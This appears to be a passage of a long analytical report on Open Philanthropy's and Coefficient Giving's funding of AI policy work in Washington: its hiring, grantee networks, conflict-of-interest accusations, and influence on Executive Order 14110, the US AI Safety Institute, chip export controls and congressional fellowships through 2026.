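| May 2026 | – | Over $140m in 2025 | US policy grantmakers; China specialist; information security specialist |

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy was hiring someone to lead its US policy engagement and advocacy and direct $10 million to $30 million. It had tried to fill much the same job, with the same amount to direct, in 2023, so either the first search had failed or the person had left. Levin, who had joined straight from university or soon after, was leading the US work in the meantime. The 2025 advertisement called staff capacity the "primary constraint" on expanding that work, and Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* repeated the phrase for a hiring round that closed in October 2025.

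The earlier round's list of goals included support for international frameworks for governing AI. The later list omitted that goal and added testing frontier systems for risks to national security. A colleague may have taken over the international work, but the change certainly doesn't suggest that this job's scope was widening.

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving advertised for someone to run a new line of work on safety practices inside frontier developers, which it called a "top strategic priority" for the team. It strongly preferred a candidate in the Bay Area.

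In May 2026, more than two and a half years after the post for Washington advocacy appeared, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* advertised a post dedicated to China. It was for a fluent Mandarin speaker to support Chinese contributions to AI safety and cooperation between China and the West. Zachary Atran had joined from a congressman's office that March to advise on US policy, and Ed Williams joined in May from the British civil service, where he had worked on AI data centres, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profiles *Zachary Atran* and *Ed Williams*.

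The largest change came on July 9, 2026, when Caleb Watney joined as managing director of public policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Muehlhauser helped recruit him "to take U.S. AI policy off his plate". Muehlhauser renamed his team "AI Governance & International Policy". The team might still make some American grants, but the plan was for Watney to take over all of them eventually.

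The split is the best evidence for the staffing explanation. Once someone else could run the Washington work, the person who had been running it put international policy in his team's name. But the Washington work gained at least as much from the split as international policy did. Watney began to hire a founding team, and Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* required all of its members to work in person at the Washington office. U.S. policy now had its own managing director and staff, while a single team handled both international policy and general AI governance.

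Unfamiliarity with other countries also became a less convincing explanation as the team changed. By 2025 several of its members worked from London, though Open Philanthropy had no office there. The funder kept saying that it lacked the staff to expand in Washington, so some good grants there were evidently still waiting for attention. A team with such a backlog will send its next recruit to Washington if it thinks the grants waiting there are better than the best ones in London or Brussels. That choice rests on a judgement about where influence matters most, and a staff shortage only amplifies the effects of that judgement.

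The team's spending is harder to trace than its job titles. The team moved more than $140 million in 2025, but only $22.3 million of that, about 16%, can be traced to federal policy grants. Some of the rest must have funded the team's other areas, such as technical governance and strategic research, and some may have gone to Washington through unpublished grants. Washington's share of the team's 2025 giving could therefore be almost anywhere above 16%. The earlier estimate that 61% to 90% of AI governance money went to federal policy covers only published grants.

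### Did open calls reach anyone new?

A funder that doesn't know whom to support abroad can invite applications, as the AI governance team did in 2024 with a request for proposals open to anyone. Coefficient Giving's examples of training programmes it might fund included GovAI's research fellowships and the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for work on European AI policy, as well as Horizon's.

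By October 16, 2024, applications had overwhelmed the staff. They kept the call for proposals open but warned that they would now reject some they would previously have taken further. The call closed in January 2026, when the team moved staff to creating its own projects.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 forum post evidently by Muehlhauser, describes how staff identify a missing organisation, recruit a founder and help start the project. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and the team would have preferred to have enough people to do both. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer grantmaker the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

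A commenter who sometimes helps another funder make grants doubted this. He named five safety organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and pointed out that the funder he helped hired people for a month or two to give away millions. Muehlhauser answered that some groups wanted a wider range of donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some were waiting in a queue that nobody had time to clear. He added that the team could not simply hire more graduates, because they would soon need experienced managers.

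The staff shortage was real, but Open Philanthropy's own standards for grants and staff made it worse. The shortage probably hurt unfamiliar applicants most, because an organisation the grantmaker already knows has a large advantage when she has only a week for a decision that needs a month.

### The people it already knew

Muehlhauser's team had much better contacts in Washington than a newcomer would have, because it had funded some of them. Matheny, CSET's founder, was running RAND by 2023, and RAND received 43% of the traceable federal policy awards from 2023 to 2025. Horizon and CNAS, which the funder also already knew, brought the share to about three-quarters.

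Relying on existing contacts is a reasonable way to give money away quickly. Open Philanthropy had watched Matheny build a research centre, so it needed less time to judge what he would do at RAND. He could spend the April 2023 gift at his discretion, so the funder could also rely on his judgement about individual projects, since its team of four could hardly have assessed them all.

The rules of the 2024 call also favoured familiar organisations. Staff looked for applicants with a track record, generally preferred research projects at established institutions, and set a higher standard for unrestricted money, which typically went to organisations that had already proved themselves. A first grant would usually be $200,000 to $2 million a year, possibly followed by a larger one. Each rule is sensible, but together they give an organisation funded in 2019 or 2022 a big head start over one founded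 in 2024.

The choice of leaders followed the same pattern. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported in what he called "an early bet". Another commenter on the May 2026 post wrote that the four early-career recruits Muehlhauser had named as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. But a recruiter said in the 2023 question session that only a minority of Open Philanthropy's hires came through referrals or networking, and that the hiring process relied heavily on anonymised tests.

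Existing contacts explain Open Philanthropy's choice of grantees better than its choice of city. It also had contacts in Oxford, where it had funded governance researchers for years, and in San Francisco, where it had its headquarters. In Washington it had helped to build a large institution, CSET, whose founder went on to run a much larger one. But it had funded CSET because it already wanted to influence the US government, so these contacts can explain why the money stayed in Washington after 2022 but not why it first went there.

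### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In Politico's 2023 investigation, critics made a more serious accusation. They said the fellows and think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded were steering Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes, which could delay rules to restrain AI companies now. They saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated the charge in Fortune and described the influence as covert. "Covert" goes too far, because Good Ventures had published its grant for the 2022 fellows, though the funder would not disclose its later spending on them.

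The links themselves are undisputed. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky, who then ran the funder, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. According to Lazzaro, the fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come there directly from OpenAI. In the 2023 job advertisement, Open Philanthropy treated some of its connections as an advantage, calling itself a "neutral-ish third party" that had relationships with senior people in AI laboratories and in government.

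Karnofsky's links are the closest, but his formal role in the grants ended early. Staff said in October 2023 that the AI teams no longer reported to him and that he did not approve grants. More than half of the traceable federal policy money awarded since 2022 came after that, in 2024 and 2025. He may still have influenced how his former colleagues thought. The 2023 advertisement asked applicants to be broadly sympathetic to the premises of several essays on AI, including his *Most Important Century* series.

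The accusation returned in September 2026 with more money attached. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures. By his figures they were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good Ventures pays for much of the AI safety field, so the field's income depends on Anthropic's share price.
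2. That includes METR, which evaluates AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Neither can afford for Anthropic to fail.
3. As Anthropic grows, its safety-minded critics and evaluators get richer, warn more loudly and gain support for rules that they would help to run.

Crozier (2026) made a similar charge three days later in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

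Bass's figures need checking against Good Ventures' tax filings. If they are right, the incentive is large, because a law that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $77 million, more than three times the traceable federal policy awards of 2025. But Bass exaggerates when he writes that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll". A company can dismiss its employees, but not the grantees of a foundation that owns its shares. A foundation can also sell its shares and keep the money even if the company later fails.

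The shares also cannot explain the early Washington grants, because Open Philanthropy awarded CSET $55 million two years before Anthropic existed. If Moskovitz held the shares himself before 2025, they might have influenced grants from 2021 onwards, but Bass's argument depends on the shares belonging to the foundation.

Coefficient Giving also has reason to care about Anthropic because the company's staff may become its donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls Coefficient Giving the biggest player among the organisations that could receive significant sums from them, and Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. A funder that hopes for someone's money may, even without being asked, avoid policies that person dislikes.

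Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said it had no comparable personal stake in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI, and shared many interests with the OpenAI Foundation. He also said that companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. The interview was published eleven days before Bass's post, so Berger was not answering the point about shares. Muehlhauser had discussed the agenda in 2023, when a questioner noted that several grantees wanted strong restrictions on open-source AI. He said that grantees' opinions differed and sometimes conflicted, and that he would hire somebody who disagreed with them, but that a person who thoroughly rejected the team's overall approach might not fit.

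### Would company ties lead to Washington?

Most of the accusation concerns which policies the network promoted. It is less clear that a company would have wanted the money spent in Washington. A developer might have preferred a single federal law that preempted dozens of state laws, and might have wanted friendly experts in the capital when Congress wrote it. But the developer had at least as much reason to want them in Brussels in 2023, when negotiators were completing a law that would bind developers like it.

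Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that some of the new groups, in a field funded by Moskovitz and others, wanted limits on the development of advanced models. Such limits would restrict OpenAI's and Anthropic's main business, but they might also protect it, because a rich company can meet licence conditions more easily than a start-up can. Support for licensing is therefore poor evidence for or against the influence of company ties, as is the fact that OpenAI's chief executive asked for it.

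Better evidence would come from policies where safety and a company's interests clearly conflict, such as strict liability for harm or a mandatory pause in training. The critics would have a strong case if grantees that backed such measures lost support once Anthropic or OpenAI objected. Continued funding from Coefficient Giving would answer them more convincingly than any denial. Records of which staff and board members recused themselves from decisions that affected Anthropic would also help.

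Coefficient Giving has two records that would test the other two explanations, and it could publish both without naming anybody. A list, by country, of the proposals that staff turned away for lack of time would show whether they missed good work in London or Brussels. The scores that staff gave to applicants in the 2024 call would show whether they held people they didn't know to a higher standard than past grantees.

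## What did the Washington funding achieve before January 2025?

Open Philanthropy's grantees contributed to several federal decisions before President Biden left office in January 2025. Nearly all of these decisions came from the White House and federal agencies, and Congress passed no general law on frontier models. Berger said the funder's money played only a "(sometimes modest) role" in the main events of 2023, and the evidence supports no stronger claim for most of the results below.

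### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Its most important provision on catastrophic risk was section 4.2 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023), which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a system's dangerous abilities and flaws. The definition covered models that could mount powerful cyberattacks, escape human control through deception, or help amateurs make biological weapons.

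Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days.

Six weeks before the order, a RAND scientist had given a Senate subcommittee the same figure of 10²⁶. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six recommendations. Two concerned companies that make synthetic DNA. The other four compare with the order's reporting rules as follows:

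| Alstott's proposal | The order's reporting rules |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; Commerce proposes a rule that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers keep models above 10²⁶ operations secure | Developers report what security they have |
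| Independent assessors review these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests |
| Companies and agencies get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No counterpart |

In a letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He exaggerated when he wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The reporting rules gave no outsider the power to hold back a model, and they did not cover smaller clusters. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the order's threshold only if each chip performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, more than twice what Nvidia's best chip could do in 2023.

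Cruz had better evidence for RAND's involvement. He cited a Politico report that Alstott and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. As chief executive, Matheny may have exaggerated his staff's importance when addressing them, but he had little reason to invent the connection.

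Biden would almost certainly have issued an AI order without RAND. He and his chief of staff had put Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, in charge of AI strategy, and by the spring of 2023 Reed thought the public was not worried enough. Reed took advice from people outside Open Philanthropy's usual circle, including the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*.

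RAND also proposed its ideas before Open Philanthropy gave it its first large AI grant in April 2023. On March 8, Matheny asked senators to consider a regulatory framework and the tracking of AI hardware (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). Officials in Biden's White House already knew Alstott because he had worked there alongside Matheny.

RAND probably influenced the details. Without its drafts, the order might have had a different threshold or no reporting duty for developers. The matching figure suggests this but doesn't prove it, because Alstott could have learned from former colleagues what they were considering. The grants may have given him and others the time to turn a general idea into usable text, but no public document shows that they did.

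The practical gain was small. Alstott described 10²⁶ operations as several times more than any existing system had needed, so the main threshold applied only to future models. A report could warn officials of a danger without obliging the company to fix it. The reporting duty had been in place for about a year when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The US AI Safety Institute

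The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities. The administration set up a new institute inside NIST for this kind of work, although the order's instructions to NIST had not mentioned one. Nover reported in *Biden preaches AI safety* that the Commerce Department assembled a consortium of about 200 companies and other organisations around the institute.

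There is little evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees brought about the institute's creation. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* connects them by reporting that RAND had shaped the order and that the institute was hurrying to appoint Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 50%. The appointment suggests that people with the funder's worries could get senior jobs at the institute, but it came after the institute was created and so can't explain its creation.

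Berger cited it as a sign that governments had become more willing to act, and did not list it among the events to which grantees had contributed. The United States would probably have wanted its own such body anyway, because Britain was setting one up and hosting a summit on the subject. Any credit due to RAND is indirect, through the tasks that section 4 gave to NIST.

The institute also had no basis in law because the bill to give it one failed. The next administration could therefore rename it without asking Congress, and by May 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Fortune, 2026).

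### Chip export controls

Open Philanthropy's influence here came through people as well as papers. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. According to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's money, but it did not pay for Buchanan's time in government, because Georgetown continued to pay him and the government reimbursed the university every month. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports.

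CSET had therefore supplied both analysis of the compute chokepoints and an official who could act on it. Of all the results, this one most closely resembles the Nunn-Lugar story, and it has the same weakness, which is that some restriction on advanced chips was likely anyway. The Commerce Department had already restricted Huawei under a different president, and both parties worried about China's military. CSET's people more plausibly affected how soon the restriction came and how well its parts fitted together.

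Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had also used the personnel act to hire AI experts. Even this critical article includes the caveat that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny and Buchanan might have pursued the same policy from another university with another donor's money.

The October 2022 controls also came before the funder expanded its Washington work. They are a result of the grants of 2019 and perhaps 2021, which supports the early strategy of building institutions. Later grantees had less visible effects. Matheny's remark about export controls presumably referred to the revised rules of October 2023. One Horizon fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that writes them.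 Both received offers to stay in government, but their profiles don't identify any rule they changed.

It is also uncertain whether influence over the controls was a benefit, given the drawbacks that Muehlhauser saw in them.

### The Horizon fellows

By October 2023, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Schumer's three partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Other current or former fellows were at the Pentagon, the State Department, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

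Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated recommendation to donors, reports a total of more than 50 fellows. It says that all of them had found placements and that all who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, though some may have arrived in 2025.

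Much of the 100% retention rate may come from selection. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he wanted people who would accept government pay in the long run. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates $70,000. Somebody who leaves a technology company for that salary has already largely decided what kind of career they want. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed did feel that Horizon had influenced their decision. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

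Some congressional offices could have taken a technical fellow from another program instead, since TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also send them to Congress.

The effect on policy is harder to see. Photographs show two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, at the first Insight Forum. But the Senate Commerce fellow, whom the committee later hired, worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. When the Chronicle asked for highlights, Zwetsloot described a fellow who had helped run the health department's free Covid test programme. He expected many of the other benefits to be "nebulous and long-term".

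Horizon says it takes no policy positions, host offices direct the fellows' work, and it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. But Politico found a fellowship document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. The document said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the funder had taken no active part in screening or placement.

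These assurances limit how much credit the funder can claim. If the hosts really decide everything, a law that a fellow helps draft is the host's achievement, and Open Philanthropy has improved the government's expertise without steering it. But if fellows bring the funder's priorities with them, the money has bought more influence, and former congressman David Skaggs had a good case for demanding full disclosure of who was behind them.

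### Attention in Congress, but no law

Experts funded by Open Philanthropy had no trouble getting to testify before Congress. When Alstott testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on September 19, 2023, the other two witnesses were the head of CSET and the director of an AI centre at CSIS (*Advanced Technology*, 2023). Open Philanthropy had funded all three witnesses' institutions. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

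In April 2023 Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of philanthropic organisations, a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the proposal wasn't final. That September Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in their framework. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its Horizon fellow was working on the plan.

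This is reasonable evidence that grantees helped make licensing respectable, although OpenAI's chief executive had asked for it too. Congress adopted neither licensing nor the new regulatory office in the Commerce Department that Romney was still proposing in December 2024. Without the grantees, Congress would presumably still have passed nothing and held fewer hearings.

### Why the credit is hard to assign

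Open Philanthropy supported groups that disagreed with one another. In his review of 2023, Berger offered an example from biosecurity: one set of researchers found that language models could help people with little training to develop pathogens, while a RAND paper reported that current models did not increase the risk. This variety is healthy for research, but it makes "our grantees contributed" an easy claim to satisfy. Suppose that a funder supports ten groups, and that each independently has a 20% chance of having recommended any given policy. The chance that at least one of them did so is

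1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

For nearly every new policy, the funder could then name a grantee that had supported it, even if no grantee had changed an official's mind. A fair test would also count the recommendations officials ignored, such as Alstott's recommendation for independent assessments.

Officials also choose their advisers. White House officials who already fear AI-assisted bioweapons will call the think tank that studies that risk, and the resulting policy will match the think tank's advice whether or not the advice made a difference. People in Washington also often move between advising and government within a few years, as Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan all did.

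Open Philanthropy was not the only donor with people in these offices. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

The witnesses also all have something to gain. A funder wants to show results and its opponents want to show undue influence, so both have reason to make the network look powerful. RAND presents itself as nonpartisan and has reason to play down that influence in public. Berger and Cruz agree that grantees helped to shape the order, but their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between an ally and an enemy would normally be. Dated drafts, or accounts from the officials who received them, would be stronger evidence.

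### Did the network draw Congress away from present harms?

Two computer scientists told Politico that any influence the network had was harmful. Deborah Raji of Berkeley called its picture of AI "almost like a caricature of the reality that we’re experiencing". She feared that it would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress had so little patience for technology that advocates might get only "one shot", so time spent on extinction would leave less for other issues.

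RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that many grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups.

On this last point the two sides were partly discussing different policies. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations spared small developers at first, but a fixed threshold catches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Obtaining a licence also costs more than writing a report. Raji's worry was therefore reasonable as an objection to licensing, but much weaker when applied to the reporting rule the government adopted.

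The order is also evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophic risk displaced concern about other harms. Its eight principles include workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and the passage on civil rights cites Venkatasubramanian's Blueprint as a foundation. Congress also heard from the critics. Venkatasubramanian and Matheny both testified at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) hearing on March 8, and Raji attended the first Insight Forum. Congress passed no major law on either kind of harm, so it is difficult to show that catastrophic risk displaced other concerns.

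The critics had a better point about resources. Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held their own briefing on civil rights in late September 2023, with Senator Cory Booker present. Raji said this loose alliance was far outmatched. Congressional staff have limited time, and a movement that pays for fellows and think tanks gets more of it than one that does not. The funding could therefore have diverted attention from these groups' concerns without any visible effect on legislation.

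### Too many researchers, too few advocates?

Another critic shared Open Philanthropy's fears but thought the field had hired the wrong people. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of forum posts, estimates that there were three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. The writer, who uses the name Mass_Driver, writes as the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied Congress for strong safety laws. He is almost certainly Jason Green-Lowe, whom Fortune (2025) names as CAIP's executive director.

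He argues that the central problem is AI developers' bad incentives, which researchers already understand fairly well but which take political effort to change. Politicians are busy and rarely work out the details of a proposal themselves, so an idea without a champion and a draft bill makes no progress. He lists eleven such "orphaned" policies, including strict liability, compulsory insurance and the monitoring of large computing clusters.

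Drafting legislation can reveal practical problems that a good research paper on licensing could miss. When CAIP showed congressional offices its model legislation, they often asked which department would run the proposed regulator. CAIP spoke to staff at NIST, learned that the agency did not regulate and did not want to start, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

The ratio of 3 researchers to 1 advocate is Green-Lowe's own estimate, and he was raising money for an advocacy group. It also depends on who counts as an advocate. He put the number of full-time advocates in the United States below 60, which implies at most about 180 researchers. If 30 of those researchers spent most of their time briefing officials and drafting proposals, as Alstott sometimes did, counting them as advocates would change the ratio to 150 to 90, or about 1.7 to 1.

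Open Philanthropy had long worried that advocacy could backfire, since a clumsy campaign can make a subject partisan or lock in a bad law. That worry also favoured research, and tax law gave its main foundation another reason to prefer it. More advocates might have saved the Future of AI Innovation Act, but the bill already had sponsors in both parties, so a lack of supporters was not the obvious reason it failed.

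Even so, the results fit Green-Lowe's argument fairly well. The funded groups did best in the executive branch, where a few experts with a good draft could persuade a few officials, and worst in Congress, where a bill needs sponsors, votes and somebody to overcome an opponent like Cruz. Open Philanthropy seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because it repeatedly searched for someone to lead US policy advocacy.

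If Green-Lowe is right, Open Philanthropy's mistake was funding the wrong kind of work. He would have moved money from researchers to lobbyists and drafters, most of whom would have had to work in Washington.

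## What lasted after the change of administration in 2025?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended developers' duty to report their largest training runs. Most of the other results lasted in some form. The testing centre at NIST kept its budget and worked with more companies, but it was renamed twice, had several heads, and stopped publishing its findings. The chip controls stayed in force with large new exceptions. Washington kept making important decisions about AI, though Open Philanthropy's grantees had no documented part in most of them.

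### What one signature could undo

The reporting duty was easy to end because Biden had created it under the Defense Production Act, which allows a president to demand information from companies but does not require him to. While the act remains in force, a later president could restore the duty just as easily, with the same threshold or a better one.

The other results had more to hold them up:

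| Result | What it depended on | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Executive order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Testing centre at NIST | A Commerce Department decision; yearly money from Congress | Open, with no permanent head |
| Early access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Renegotiated and extended to more companies |
| Chip export controls | Commerce Department rules under a 2018 law | In force, with licences for some chips that officials once refused |
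| Expert officials and fellows | Individual jobs | Biden's appointees gone; Horizon still placing fellows |

None of these is a law in which Congress set duties for AI developers. Such a law would have been the hardest to reverse, since repeal needs majorities in both chambers and usually sixty votes in the Senate. The next administration could change everything in the table except the centre's budget without Congress's approval.

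### The testing centre

NIST had described the AI Safety Institute as a product of Biden's order, which made it an obvious target. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. But by then it was an office in an established agency, with staff, a budget and signed agreements, and the new administration found uses for it.

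The most important things to last were the institute's agreements with developers to test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to this in August 2024, and in May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. Officials could examine models before their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI action plan, according to the official announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The institute's main job under Biden therefore outlasted the order and grew, although companies could still refuse to take part.

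Congress helped keep the centre open. It rejected the administration's proposed cuts and kept the budget at its 2024 and 2025 level of $10 million a year, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. That is very little for the task. It is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and less than half of the $22.3 million in federal policy awards that can be traced to Open Philanthropy in 2025.

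Changes in the centre's leadership did more damage. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials disliked his time at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the department's vaguer account, that it decided to go in another direction while Burns was completing his paperwork. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became the centre's acting director.

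By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. The White House had also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

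Berger and Oehlsen had listed "visibility" into AI systems' abilities as one of the three aims of their grants, along with safeguards and the capacity to respond. They wanted companies, civil society and governments to have it, but a centre that tests models and publishes nothing doesn't give it to civil society.

The centre's duties were still changing in June 2026. An executive order that month called for tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which models should count as a "covered frontier model", according to the standards body ANSI (2026). A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) proposed writing the director's duties into law, including improving defences against people who tamper with models, talk them past their safeguards or copy their abilities. Such a law would give the centre the legal basis that the Future of AI Innovation Act failed to provide.

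In September Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

No grantee is known to have saved it. OpenAI, by contrast, publicly asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

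### Chip exports

The October 2022 controls are Commerce Department rules, so they did not lapse when Biden left. But the department can rewrite export rules quickly, usually without a period of public comment, and it changed course several times:

1. In May 2025 it withdrew a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy.
2. In April 2025 it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the limits of October 2023. That summer it let sales resume, in return for 15% of the revenue.
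3. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200 if the government got 25%. The next month the department began to consider such licences case by case, where sellers had previously expected a refusal.

None of these steps lifted the controls on chipmaking equipment, the part that Muehlhauser valued most and the part closest to CSET's early research. The licensing system also survived, but while Biden's officials had used it to keep chips away from China, Trump's used it to raise money and, in June 2026, to take two of Anthropic's models offline. This is another form of the sign uncertainty of 2020, because a funder that helps a government acquire a power cannot choose what the next government does with it.

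Grantees are not known to have influenced any of these decisions. The 2025 awards to RAND, CNAS and IAPS funded people who study such questions. Their advice may have slowed or limited the retreat, but it didn't prevent it.

### The people

Political appointees leave with their president. Buchanan, who had helped design the chip controls, lost his White House post when Biden's term ended. Career officials and congressional aides are more likely to stay, and Horizon's fellows often took those jobs. Founders Pledge's retention figure is undated, so it doesn't show how many fellows stayed in government after January 2025.

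The fellowship itself survived, and the Senate still listed it in 2026. People also moved out of government. Zachary Atran left a congressman's office for Coefficient Giving, which gave the funder more knowledge of Congress and left the congressman's office with less.

Burns's four days at the institute show the limits of a strategy based on people. There is no sign that he was a funded fellow, but he had the sort of background the strategy relied on, with years of technical work on AI safety at leading companies. Such a record had qualified Paul Christiano for a senior job at the same institute under Biden, but by 2026 having done that work at Anthropic could disqualify a candidate.

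Horizon could settle much of this by publishing where each of its early fellows worked in January 2025 and where they work now. The relevant comparison is with TechCongress fellows from the same years, since many people leave congressional jobs after an election regardless of who paid for their training.

### The campaign against effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy had funded the movement's growth for years, and many of its members went into AI safety. In September 2026, the Trump administration began treating the movement as a political enemy.

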